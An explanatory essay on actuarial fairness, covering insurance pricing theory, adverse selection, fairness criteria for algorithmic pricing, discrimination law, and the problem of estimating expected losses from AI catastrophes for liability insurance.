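# Actuarial fairness: charging for expected loss in algorithmic pricing and in insurance against AI catastrophes

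## What is an actuarially fair premium, and why do critics doubt that it is fair?

An actuarially fair premium equals the policyholder's expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, have used it as a benchmark for about three centuries. Much of the industry also treats it as a standard of justice, reasoning that people who pose the same risk should pay the same price and people who pose more risk should pay more. Lawyers, economists and philosophers dispute its use as a standard of justice. The dispute now extends to algorithms that price people's risk and to proposals to make AI developers insure against catastrophes.

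### From expected loss to a market price

If a policy covers losses L1, L2 and so on, with probabilities p1, p2 and so on over the year, the fair premium is p1 × L1 + p2 × L2 + … Heras, Pradier and Teira (2020), in *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, describe a policy with an 18 per cent chance of paying out 50 and a 1 per cent chance of paying out 100, which otherwise pays nothing. Its fair premium is 9 + 1 = 10, although no customer gets exactly 10 back.

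No insurer could survive by charging only the expected loss. To show why people pool risks, the philosopher Xavier Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, imagines ten merchants, each with a $1,000 shipment at sea and a 10 per cent chance of losing it. Each pays $100 into a pool that compensates anyone who loses a shipment. If exactly one is lost, everyone ends up with $900 instead of a gamble between $1,000 and nothing. But if the voyages are independent, there is about one chance in four that two or more shipments are lost, and then the pool is short. A larger pool makes the average loss more predictable, but an insurer still needs capital for bad years, money for staff and profit, and some allowance for errors in its probabilities. It pays for these with the loading, which is whatever it charges above the expected loss.

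Buyers accept some loading because most of them are risk-averse, which means they prefer a certain cost to a gamble with the same average. At a fair premium, a risk-averse buyer would choose full cover. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, began from that result and then added the insurer's costs. The best policy then has a deductible, so the policyholder bears the loss up to a set amount and the insurer covers the rest.

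Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Each member of group J has a 6 per cent chance every year of losing $10,000, and each member of group K has a 10 per cent chance. Ignoring loading, the fair premiums are $600 and $1,000, and an insurer that charges everyone the same price needs $800 to break even. Suppose also that people will pay at most a quarter more than their expected loss, which is $750 in J and $1,250 in K. At $800 the members of J leave, and the insurer has to raise the price to $1,000 to cover K alone. The members of K then pay what they would have paid under separate prices, and the members of J have no cover, although they would have bought it at $600.

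This is adverse selection, in which people at high risk buy more insurance and people at low risk buy less because the price does not reflect their risk. With many groups instead of two, each departure can push the price up and drive out the next-safest group, a process insurers call a death spiral. Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, traces the economic theory to George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. Akerlof argued that when one side knows more than the other, the price not only balances supply and demand but also affects the quality of what comes to market, so changing it may make matters worse.

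Insurers who cannot tell J from K may still get them to sort themselves. In Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 model, which Siegelman also sets out, an insurer offers full cover at the high-risk price and a cheaper policy with a large deductible. Suppose the cheaper policy costs $180 and pays only $3,000 of the $10,000 loss, and that people value partial cover, like full cover, at a quarter more than its expected payout. A member of K buys full cover, because it brings a gain of $250, while the small policy would bring $195 (cover worth $375, less the price). A member of J buys the small policy and gains $45, but would have gained $150 from full cover at $600. The market survives, but the low-risk members of J are left underinsured.

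The industry's usual remedy is risk classification, sorting policyholders into groups with similar expected losses and charging each group its own price. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, describe it as using observable characteristics to narrow the information gap. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* lists three purposes for it: financial soundness, enhanced fairness and economic incentive. Insurers also face a separate problem, moral hazard, in which policyholders take less care because an insurer will pay for the loss. If members of J grow careless once they have cover and their risk rises to 7 per cent, their fair premium rises to $700.

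Another way to keep J in the pool is to make insurance compulsory at $800. Members of J then pay $200 a year more than their expected loss and members of K $200 less. This arrangement, in which people at low risk subsidise people at high risk, is called solidarity. (Landes's merchants practise only chance solidarity, since they all face the same risk and differ only in luck.) Both approaches have drawbacks in disaster insurance. Chalkias (2025) writes in *That's Not Fair* that, as extreme weather raises losses, premiums proportional to risk become unaffordable for many people in exposed areas, while subsidised premiums may leave them with less reason to take precautions.

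### How expected value got the name "fair"

Heras and colleagues argue that the link between fairness and expected value is a "historical contingency". They trace it back to Aristotle, who held that if two people have equal claims on a good but have received unequal shares a and b, each should justly receive the mean, (a + b)/2. In the sixteenth century the Dominican theologian Domingo de Soto applied this idea to ventures with uncertain outcomes, holding that partners should divide the proceeds in proportion to the risks they run, and so equally if their risks are equal. In 1657 Christiaan Huygens reasoned that an equal chance of a or b is worth (a + b)/2, and that this is the just price for taking over an interrupted game of chance.

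The French jurist Jean Domat gave a rival account in 1689. He held that a bargain about an uncertain event was just when both sides were equally ignorant of the outcome, and that no calculation was needed. His example was a group of partners who fund dowries for whichever of them turn out to have daughters.

Mortality tables seemed to offer a firmer basis for prices, but the early ones disagreed. Using records from Breslau, Edmond Halley put the odds against dying within the year at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50, and proposed pricing life annuities accordingly. Other tables followed, and when Heras and colleagues compared the annuity prices that the early tables imply, they found that the highest was 80 per cent above the lowest at age 6 and 60 per cent above it at age 20. In Hanover, a widows' pension fund founded in 1767 proved unsound, and subscribers refused to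 pay, arguing that its designers had miscalculated. The Leipzig jurists who heard the case answered, in Domat's spirit, that nobody who signed had known how long a person would live.

Despite these objections, a large pool that collects less than its expected losses will still fail. But solvency depends only on the total collected. It gives the insurer a reason to collect $1,600 from each pair of one J and one K, but not to charge one of them $600 and the other $1,000. Dividing the total this way needs a separate justification, either that the pool will collapse without it or that it is just.

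### Abraham: accuracy does not settle who should pay

The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham doubted that any single principle could settle how insurance costs should be divided. *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (Abraham, 1985) argues that insurance both assesses risk, which suggests that people with different predicted losses should pay different prices, and distributes risk, since a group collectively bears its members' losses. Attitudes toward insurance therefore "always seem to be pulling in two directions". Changing how people are classified alters both their incentives to be careful and who shares whose losses.

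Abraham's *Distributing Risk* (1986) groups concerns about a rating variable into three categories, which can serve as tests. The first, accuracy and equity, is whether the variable separates people whose expected losses differ. The second, control and causality, is whether policyholders can change the characteristic and whether it helps cause the loss or is only correlated with it. The third is whether the variable is suspect, as race is and as sex and age may be.

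People can reject a rating factor without doubting that it predicts losses. Kilometres driven at night predict car accidents, and the causal link is easy to see. Yet Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) report in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* that only 30 per cent of Americans accept night-time kilometres as a rating factor, because the charge would fall on people who work night shifts.

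An insurer that aims only for accuracy also has no reason to stop dividing people into smaller groups. Suppose half of group K has an 8 per cent risk and half has a 12 per cent risk. The $1,000 premium is right for K on average but wrong for every person in it, and better data would support prices of $800 and $1,200. More data would split those groups again. At the limit, an insurer that knew someone was about to lose $10,000 would charge them $10,000, and there would be nothing left to insure. The underlying difficulty is that one person belongs to many groups, each of which gives a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Heras and colleagues think it made early actuaries sceptical of mortality tables. Every premium short of the limit averages over some differences, so a defender of classification has to say which differences a premium may ignore. Insurers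 most often appeal to adverse selection.

### Baker: insurers help to make the problem they cite

That defence is roughly that classification may be unpleasant, but without it low-risk customers will leave and everyone will be worse off. Insurers have long reasoned this way. A 1905 treatise, quoted by the legal scholar Tom Baker, warned that without a medical examiner, the people in the poorest health would be the first to buy insurance.

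Baker (2003), in *Containing the Promise of Insurance*, argues that insurers themselves create and shape adverse selection, which is usually attributed to customers knowing things that the insurer does not. Baker calls it a "dual" problem because the steps an insurer takes against it can cause the break-up of the pool that they were meant to prevent.

In the J and K example, suppose the law obliges everyone to buy cover, two insurers both charge $800, and their pools are stable. One insurer then finds a characteristic that identifies members of J and offers them $650, so they move to it. The other insurer has only K left, loses $200 on each customer, and must either raise its price or start classifying too. Customers didn't need private knowledge of their own risk for this to happen. To the second insurer, this looks like adverse selection, and classification looks like the only protection,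 even though a competitor's classification caused the problem.

Insurers can also sort buyers by risk without charging them different prices. Baker (2011) counts "risk classification by design" among the main obstacles to the solidarity that the US health insurance law of 2010 was meant to achieve. Perks such as gym membership, which private health plans for older Americans have used to attract members, illustrate how a product can sort its buyers.

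If competition among insurers causes much of the damage, a rule that binds all insurers could prevent it, as could a duty to buy insurance. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman 2004) describes how Massachusetts took the second route in 1973. Its legislature concluded that people at low risk were not buying mental health cover, which drove up the price for others. It treated this adverse selection as a reason to override the market and required health insurers to include the cover in general policies.

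Baker supports the point with three American episodes: a nineteenth-century controversy over age-based prices in fraternal societies, a mid-twentieth-century one over experience rating in unemployment insurance (setting contributions by past claims), and the late-twentieth-century effort to exclude battered women from life, health and disability insurance. Baker concludes that classification reflects moral commitments and is not a neutral technical fix. In the last episode, even if abuse raises expected claims, an insurer that charges more for it makes the victim pay for someone else's violence.

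But customers do sometimes know more than insurers, and where insurance is voluntary, a ban on classification cannot make members of J pay $800. Siegelman's 2004 review of the evidence, however, concluded that for the most part customers don't outpredict their insurers, death spirals aren't a serious danger in practice, and people at low risk don't end up with rationed cover. One reason is that cautious people may both run lower risks and want more insurance. If members of J were cautious enough to pay $850, the pool at $800 would hold. Twenty years later, Siegelman thought that almost nothing about selection can be settled without looking at the particular market.

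The actuary Thomas (2017) goes further in *Loss Coverage* and argues that some adverse selection is desirable. Thomas's measure is loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance compensates. In the example below, each group has 100 people, the groups together expect 16 losses a year, and members now differ in how much they will pay. The numbers of buyers are invented, and each price is set so that the insurer breaks even.

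| Pricing | Premium | Buyers in J | Buyers in K | Expected losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fair premiums | $600 and $1,000 | 50 | 50 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| One price, some of J leave | $895 | 25 | 70 | 8.5 of 16 (53%) |
| One price, all of J leave | $1,000 | 0 | 50 | 5 of 16 (31%) |

In the middle row, fewer people have insurance than under separate premiums (95 against 100), so economists would normally count it as a failure. But insurance pays for more of the damage, because the people who joined are more likely to suffer it. When too many people leave, as in the bottom row, insurance pays for less of the damage. Even in the middle row, 25 members of J lose their cover, and the 25 who stay pay $295 more. Whether the gain justifies these losses depends on what the insurance is for, and they are easier to accept for health insurance than for car insurance.

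### Landes: what is the principle fair about?

Even if adverse selection did not justify charging J $600 and K $1,000, one could still argue that this division is just. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, Landes (2015) asks in what sense the principle is about fairness, then raises objections to the claim that it is fair. Insurance is a form of cooperation, and a rule for premiums divides the gains and burdens of cooperating. Landes thinks the matter is pressing because the concept has influenced reforms of public insurance, where we can't assume that a commercial rule is the right one.

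Landes gives a reason for doubt in the earlier working paper. Strictly actuarial schemes leave existing inequalities as they are and deal only with the variation that comes from chance. A member of K pays $400 a year more than a member of J whether the extra risk comes from reckless driving or from an inherited disease. Defending that requires a further view about who ought to bear the cost of risks that people did not choose.

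One egalitarian defence of risk-based pricing compares what each person gains from being insured, measured as the most they would pay minus what they do pay, rather than premiums alone. If the law made everyone buy at $800, a member of K would gain $450 and a member of J would lose $50. At actuarially fair premiums, the member of K would gain $250 and the member of J $150. The total is $400 either way, but the second division is much more equal. On this view, neither party has a better claim to the benefit, since neither could have produced it alone, and help for people with bad luck should come from taxes.

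The reply does show that a flat price is not obviously the egalitarian one, but it has two weak points. First, if the goal is equal gains, the premiums should be $550 for J and $1,050 for K, which would leave each $200 better off but make the high-risk group subsidise the low-risk one. Few people would call that fair, and it is not actuarially fair either. Second, the calculation counts only what happens inside the insurance contract. K's members value cover more because they stand to lose more, and treating this as a larger benefit to be evened out ignores the disadvantage that troubled the critics. That is a serious omission for basic health care, where the state has not in fact provided the help through taxes.

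Heras and colleagues answer Landes differently, by rejecting the idea of an independently correct premium. Landes had doubted that customers could make an informed agreement about premiums, since they cannot estimate their own risks and it is unclear how a population's figures apply to one person. The contractarian reply is that there is no independently correct figure that customers could fail to know. For example, sophisticated mortality models differ by 11 years on the life expectancy of Japanese women in 2070. Regulators keep insurers' estimates close together through solvency rules and decide which rating factors insurers may use. Customers can then judge which price suits them. Heras and colleagues follow Domat in holding that a fair price is whatever the parties agree on while they are equally uncertain about the event and neither hides anything relevant.

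That avoids the search for a true expected loss, and it explains why fraud by either side is unfair. It also allows a wide range of prices. If K's members and their insurer both know that the risk is 10 per cent and settle on $1,200, the price is fair by this standard, even though it is $200 above the expected loss and K's members may have agreed only because they had no alternative.

Heras and colleagues test their view on the case of Ed Stein, an American who at 65, in good health, chose a private Medicare Advantage plan over the traditional public scheme with supplementary cover. Seven years later he had severe cancer, and the plan included no good local specialist. Switching to the traditional scheme was practically impossible, because after an initial six-month window insurers may refuse supplementary cover to people who are already ill, or charge them more. Heras and colleagues consider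 Stein's exclusion fair unless someone misled him when he joined, since neither he nor the insurer could have foreseen the diagnosis. Stein said of choosing health cover that "it is almost impossible to figure it out". They reply that customers report similar satisfaction with both schemes and seldom switch between them. But low switching is poor evidence that people chose well, since Stein could no longer switch when he wanted to.

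## Is an algorithm fair to people if it prices their risk accurately?

Machine learning lets insurers predict losses from far more data than a traditional rating table could hold. Researchers who study such algorithms test their accuracy by checking calibration, which means that people with the same predicted loss have that loss on average. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023) show in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* that calibration corresponds closely to actuarial fairness. If an insurer sets each premium equal to the predicted loss and the predictions are calibrated, people who pay $1,000 cost the insurer $1,000 each on average.

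### Accurate prices and equal prices

Whether a price is calibrated depends on which groups are checked. Members of J and K have expected losses of $600 and $1,000, so a flat price of $800 is calibrated for the whole pool but wrong for both groups. Fröhlich and Williamson describe a spectrum. At one end, everyone is in a single group, and calibration requires only that total premiums match total claims, which is compatible with full solidarity. At the other end, every combination of recorded characteristics has its own price. An insurer's prices can be calibrated at either end, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine how finely to divide people.

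Discrimination law is concerned with protected groups, which share a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Calibration by groups requires that, for every price p and every protected group g,

average loss of the members of g who pay p = p.

Fröhlich and Williamson link solidarity to a different criterion, independence, under which prices have the same distribution in every protected group. Independence implies equal average prices, and even that weaker condition conflicts with calibration by groups. Under calibration, the members of K who pay a given price have an average loss equal to that price, so K's average premium must equal its average loss, $1,000. Likewise, J's average premium must be $600. The two averages can be equal only if the groups' expected losses are equal, so more data would not resolve the conflict. Computer scientists have proved similar impossibility theorems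 for other algorithmic scores, which Fröhlich and Williamson find unsurprising given the older dispute in insurance.

According to one defence of accurate pricing, private insurers should meet a slightly weaker form of calibration called sufficiency. Among people who pay the same premium, expected claims should not depend on the protected group. The argument starts from what customers buy. If everyone pays $800, members of J buy an expected payout of $600 and members of K buy one of $1,000. Insurers can also check sufficiency from each group's average claims at each price, whereas nobody can observe one person's expected loss.

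The argument assumes that private insurers owe their customers only chance solidarity. Anyone who thinks J should help pay for an inherited disease in K will see the unequal payouts as the purpose of the scheme. Sufficiency also tests only averages, so an insurer that charges everyone in K $1,000 passes even if risks differ within K.

### Leaving the group out of the data

Legislators often respond to unequal prices by forbidding insurers to use the protected characteristic. Suppose the law bans pricing by membership of J or K, and customers live in two postcodes of equal size. K makes up 80 per cent of customers in North and 20 per cent in South, and postcode has no effect of its own on losses. An algorithm trained on postcodes will still predict average claims of 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $600 = $920 in North and $680 in South. If the insurer charges those amounts, members of K pay $872 on average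 and members of J pay $728.

Postcode is then a proxy variable, a permitted rating factor that carries information about a forbidden one. Barry and Charpentier recall in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) that US insurers and lenders once deliberately drew boundaries around Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. A machine-learning model can produce a similar result without anyone intending it.

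The postcode prices satisfy neither criterion. The two groups' average prices differ, and in North people with expected losses of $600 and $1,000 all pay $920. K's members pay on average $144 more than J's but $128 less than their own expected losses, so whether they have a complaint depends on which comparison is used. The prices are least accurate for members of J in North, who pay $320 too much because their neighbours' higher expected losses raise the price, and for members of K in South, who pay $320 too little.

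Barry and Charpentier cite a 2017 analysis of major US car insurers by Larson and colleagues, which found that liability premiums were 10 per cent higher on average in postcodes associated with minority populations. Only a comparison with claims could show whether the premiums accurately reflected risk.

Even an accurate proxy can be hard to defend. Credit scores predict insurance losses, and US insurers told regulators that a good score reflects careful behaviour. Representatives of the public replied that the scores predict whether people file a claim after an accident, not whether they have one, which would mean that insurers were charging people more for being poor.

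### Removing the proxy effect

Deleting the protected characteristic fails because the algorithm can partly reconstruct it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a correction. Write L(x, J) for the expected loss of a member of J with permitted characteristics x, such as a postcode, and L(x, K) for a member of K. An algorithm that ignores the group in effect charges

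L(x, J) × (J's share of people with x) + L(x, K) × (K's share of people with x).

The shares change from one postcode to the next, and this is how information about the group gets into the price. The discrimination-free price replaces them with shares that are the same everywhere:

L(x, J) × (J's share of the whole pool) + L(x, K) × (K's share of the whole pool).

Here both shares are one half, so the price is $800 in both postcodes.

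Suppose that postcode does affect losses, because heavier traffic adds $100 to everyone's expected loss in North. The discrimination-free prices become $900 in North and $800 in South, and the $100 difference is the effect of traffic. If the insurer merely left group membership out of its model, the prices would be $1,020 and $680. Under the discrimination-free prices, members of K still pay $60 more on average than members of J, because more of K's members live in North.

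Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health example in which women claim more often than men and make up 85 per cent of smokers but only 30 per cent of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, smokers appear to claim 30 per cent more often than non-smokers. Applying the formula to the same figures removes the part of that difference that arises because most smokers are women. This leaves a difference of about 9 per cent, so smokers still pay more.

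Independence would forbid even that remaining difference if it made women's prices higher on average. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, reject independence for this reason. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) adds a model in which the permitted factors fully explain losses without the protected characteristic. The resulting price is free of proxy discrimination by construction, yet it fails independence, sufficiency and a third common criterion, separation, which compares the prices of people who went on to have the same claims. Failing a group test therefore does not prove that an algorithm has used a proxy.

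The correction is unnecessary if the group adds no information about losses once the insurer knows the permitted factors. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that in this case, dropping the group already gives the discrimination-free price. Plaintiffs in US cases of the 1980s made a similar point about car insurance. They argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove fewer miles, so insurers should charge for mileage and not for sex.

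The condition will not hold exactly in most portfolios, and the correction has drawbacks. The insurer has to collect the protected data to estimate L(x, J) and L(x, K), which customers may resent. It may also collect too little in premiums. If traffic in North adds $200 to the losses of K's members and nothing to J's, the formula gives prices of $900 and $800, an average of $850, while claims average $880. Lindholm and colleagues identified this problem and proposed ways to make up the shortfall.

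The formula also gives insurers a reason to avoid some customers, so a rule about prices can fail if insurers remain free to turn people away. In the original example, an insurer that charges $800 everywhere loses $120 on the average customer in North and gains $120 on the average customer in South. In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge Black customers more than white ones. As Barry and Charpentier recount, Frederick Hoffman, whose work Prudential supported, then published figures on Black mortality and argued that insurers could comply only by refusing to insure Black Americans.

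### Prices for individuals

Another response is to stop pricing people as members of groups. Car insurers can install devices that record speed and acceleration, then charge each driver based on how they drive. Barry and Charpentier describe a change in what people regard as fair, from sharing uncertainty within a class to paying for one's own behaviour. But they note that studies up to 2022 had found little change in insurers' pricing models beyond pilot schemes.

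Individual prices still depend on other people's claims. An algorithm predicts a driver's losses from those of drivers with similar records, a group that Fröhlich and Williamson call the "hidden collective". Customers can no longer see whom the insurer has grouped them with. Barry and Charpentier (2023), in *Melting contestation*, think this makes prices harder to challenge, because people who cannot see that they share a disadvantage are less likely to organise against it. Mathematical tests of fairness do not solve this problem, because they can only test for unfairness to groups that someone has already recognised as needing protection.

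Charging people for their behaviour also requires a view about which behaviour they can fairly be held responsible for. Researchers knew in the 1960s that smoking shortened lives considerably, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, when smoking had become less acceptable.

Fröhlich and Williamson take up the deeper objection that an average cost describes the insurer's position and not the customer's. An insurer with 10,000 members of K can expect about 1,000 losses a year, so $1,000 per member is close to what it will pay, but any one member will lose either $10,000 or nothing. A price can be right for the insurer without being fair to that member, and better prediction narrows the group without removing the difference. The objection undermines the idea that a person simply owes the accurate premium. But it doesn't lead to an alternative figure, and $800 is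 also an average over people who will mostly lose nothing.

### Pool size and the total bill

The comparison so far has assumed a fixed total cost, so charging one group less means charging the other more. Donahue and Barocas (2021), in *Better Together?*, drop that assumption, because a larger pool needs a smaller margin per person for bad years. In their model the insurer collects expected claims plus twice the standard deviation of total claims, which leaves about a 2.3 per cent chance of a shortfall.

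In one example, 500 people have a 2 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and another 500 have a 2.5 per cent chance. In separate pools, members of the two groups pay $32.52 and $38.96 each. In a single pool with a flat price, everyone pays $31.88, so the low-risk group gains even though it subsidises the other. If the second group's risk is 4 per cent, the flat price rises to $40.77 and the low-risk group would pay less in its own pool. The insurer could still keep that group in the shared pool by charging its members $32.52 and the others about $49, which is less than the $57.53 they would pay in a pool of their own.

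These savings depend on the pools being small. With 500,000 people in each group and the original risks, the low-risk group's price under the same formula is $20.40 in its own pool and $22.80 in a flat-price pool, so the conflict returns. Donahue and Barocas also leave out health insurance and assume that prices don't affect how careful people are. Their result matters most for small mutual insurers and specialist lines, where splitting the pool can raise the cost for everyone.

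### A scale between the two ideals

If neither ideal is acceptable in full, an insurer or regulator could choose a point between them. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) sets that point with a number α between 0 and 1. Among people with the same permitted characteristics, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. Each such group's premiums must also cover its expected losses. Among prices that meet both conditions, the method chooses those that predict losses with the smallest mean squared error.

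The table applies the method to the postcode example, where postcode again has no effect of its own. The last row shows the discrimination-free price for comparison.

| Pricing | K in North | J in North | K in South | J in South | K's average | J's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α of 0.6 or less | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | $600 |
| α = 0.8 | $966 | $772 | $820 | $656 | $936 | $679 |
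| α = 1 | $920 | $920 | $680 | $680 | $872 | $728 |
| Discrimination-free | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 |

Zhang and colleagues call the α = 1 end "solidarity", but the price there comes from dropping the group, which leaves the proxy effect intact. A regulator who set α to 1 would still leave K paying $144 more than J. At any lower value that has an effect, two people who differ only in their group pay different prices, which is direct discrimination where the law protects that characteristic.

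They tested the method with neural networks on simulated portfolios of 10,000 people and on a US health insurance dataset, with sex as the protected characteristic. In one simulation where women cost more than men, the squared error rose from about 1,660 at α = 0.01 to 1,700 at 0.4, 3,350 at 0.6 and 12,800 at 0.99. In the health data, the error stayed at 10.4 up to α = 0.6, then rose to 10.7 at 0.8 and 17.0 at 0.99. On average, the α-fair prices exceeded expected losses, while prices from the discrimination-free formula fell below them. Lindholm and colleagues had proposed corrections for that shortfall.

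Zhang and colleagues suggest using such error curves to choose α. The curves show how much accuracy each step towards equal prices loses, and in the health data most steps lose very little. They cannot show how much accuracy is worth giving up. If women cost much more than men, the curve will be steep, but that is also when the choice matters most to women.

A single scale can also hide errors for individuals. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) separates three decisions: how to sort people into classes, what average price to set for each class, and how much money to move between classes. With classes based only on postcode, an insurer could charge $1,133 in North and $467 in South. On average, K would pay its expected loss of $1,000 and J its expected loss of $600, but every customer would be overcharged or undercharged by $133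 or $533. Hansen and colleagues prove more generally that the individual mispricing needed to reach a target for group averages depends on how the groups are spread across the classes.

### What courts and legislators have chosen

The US Supreme Court rejected accurate group prices in two employment cases. In *Manhart* (1978), the Los Angeles water and power department had made women contribute 14.84 per cent more than men to its pension fund because women live longer on average. The court held that this was illegal sex discrimination. In *Norris* (1983), it applied the same reasoning to a plan that paid women smaller monthly pensions for equal contributions. It held that "even a true generalization about [a] class cannot justify class-based treatment". The rulings apply to employers and do not ban sex-based insurance prices in general. Barry and Charpentier report the criticism that *Norris*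 weakened solidarity, because a right to be treated as an individual can also justify ever finer pricing.

The EU went further in 2011, when the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let member states allow sex-based premiums supported by data (*Test-Achats*, case C-236/09). Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women the same for new contracts. The European Commission's guidelines still permit factors correlated with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. By that standard, an insurer could charge for North's traffic but not for a postcode that merely indicates who lives there.

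Barry and Charpentier argue that such a ban leaves a dilemma. If insurers ignore sex, average prices for men and women will still differ because other pricing factors are correlated with sex. If insurers use sex to equalise the averages, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical will pay different prices. They conclude that no tariff can avoid both results, which is too strong, because a flat price of $800 avoids both. But insurers do face the dilemma whenever they charge for factors that are more common in one group.

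Colorado's SB 21-169, enacted in July 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. A disproportionately bad outcome for a group counts as unfair only if it exceeds what the correlation with losses and costs can reasonably justify. An insurer in the postcode example could therefore argue that K's higher average price is lawful because K's losses are higher still. The state's regulator has required life insurers to govern and document their use of such data since November 2023, and extended the rules to private car and health insurers in October 2025.

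Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. Providers must examine their training data for bias, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Insurers must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They govern how an insurer builds and checks its model, but do not require it to choose calibration or equal average prices.

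## Can anyone work out the expected loss from an AI catastrophe?

An insurer that misjudges group K's risk can correct the premium at the next renewal, because it sees many losses every year. Nobody has a similar record of losses from catastrophes caused by AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. To set a fair premium, an insurer would have to guess the probability and size of each possible loss, and its list of possible losses may be incomplete.

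### Why the average is hard to find

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If it has a 1 in 400 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $250 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year. An insurer would need a very long time to tell from experience which chance is right. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is 78 per cent in the first case and 99.5 per cent in the second, so an insurer that collected $5 million a year when it needed $250 million would probably look profitable for a hundred years.

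Tail risk, the risk of a very rare and very large loss, can also outweigh all the losses that insurers do observe. If everyday AI accidents cost a steady $20 million a year, the total expected loss is either $270 million or $25 million, depending almost entirely on the estimate for an event that has never happened. Records of everyday accidents also go out of date quickly. Insurance claims over bad advice from chatbots are poor evidence about the risks of AI agents that move money or run software.

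Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot list all the harms that the most advanced AI models might cause. By contrast, when regulators assess a new drug that might harm the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only have to estimate how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer can add up expected losses only for the first two groups, so even if it estimates their probabilities correctly, its total will be too low by an unknown amount.

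Losses may also arrive together. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, points out that so many companies rely on a few AI models that one model's failure could cause thousands of losses at once. Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The fair premium is $10,000 each. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims a year and rarely more than twenty. If the losses happen only when a model they all use fails for everyone at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The fair premium is still $10,000, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion and has to recover the cost of that capital through the loading.

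### What a quoted price reveals

Insurers do name prices for some of this risk. Drawing on conversations with insurers, Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a few might cover an AI developer's catastrophic liability up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would offer cover much above $500 million. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, but finished the research before joining and received no company funding for it.

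On a policy with a $300 million limit, that price is $18 million to $30 million a year. Assuming every claim is for the full limit, the price is actuarially fair only if the yearly chance of a claim is 6 to 10 per cent, or about one claim every 10 to 17 years. If the yearly chance were 1 in 400, the fair premium would be $750,000, and the quoted price would be 24 to 40 times as high.

Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of it is loading. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes passing the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. It assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the sum at risk and adds a loading of four to six times that amount for uncertainty, which gives a yearly price of 10 to 14 per cent. On past catastrophe bonds, the loading was roughly two to five times the expected loss. If insurers added the same multiples for AI risk, Trout's prices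 would imply an expected loss of between 1 and 3.3 per cent of the limit. But investors in hurricane bonds have long weather records, and an insurer with no records may well add more.

You also can't infer much about the size of a catastrophe from the price of capped cover. A $300 million policy would pay 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion loss. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 400 a year, the insurer expects to pay $750,000 a year, while the expected harm is $250 million a year. The insurer would have no reason to charge more if the catastrophe cost $1 trillion, since it would still pay only $300 million.

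### Insurers' record with earlier catastrophes

Trout looks at how insurers priced four other kinds of catastrophe and concludes that they do fairly well with "known unknowns" (risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely) but badly with risks they have not thought of.

Nuclear power is the best evidence for the first claim. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one case of serious damage to a reactor core in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate had been one in 20,000, a fiftyfold difference, as large as the one between the two premiums for the $100 billion loss. In 1992 a study of actual accidents supported the insurers' estimate. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes their figure as "within the right order of magnitude". That is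 far better than the official estimate, but a premium based on it could still be several times too high or too low.

Some of that success may have been due to caution. Premiums include loading, so unless an analyst removes it, the accident rate they imply will be higher than the one the insurers believed. Nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. Core damage is a single, well-defined event. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, inspects each site and adjusts its premium, and its ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports. One hundred reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in four years, whereas five AI developers would take 80 years to accumulate as many developer-years. The pool has also never had to price the worst meltdowns in full, because its policies have limits. After inflation, its maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

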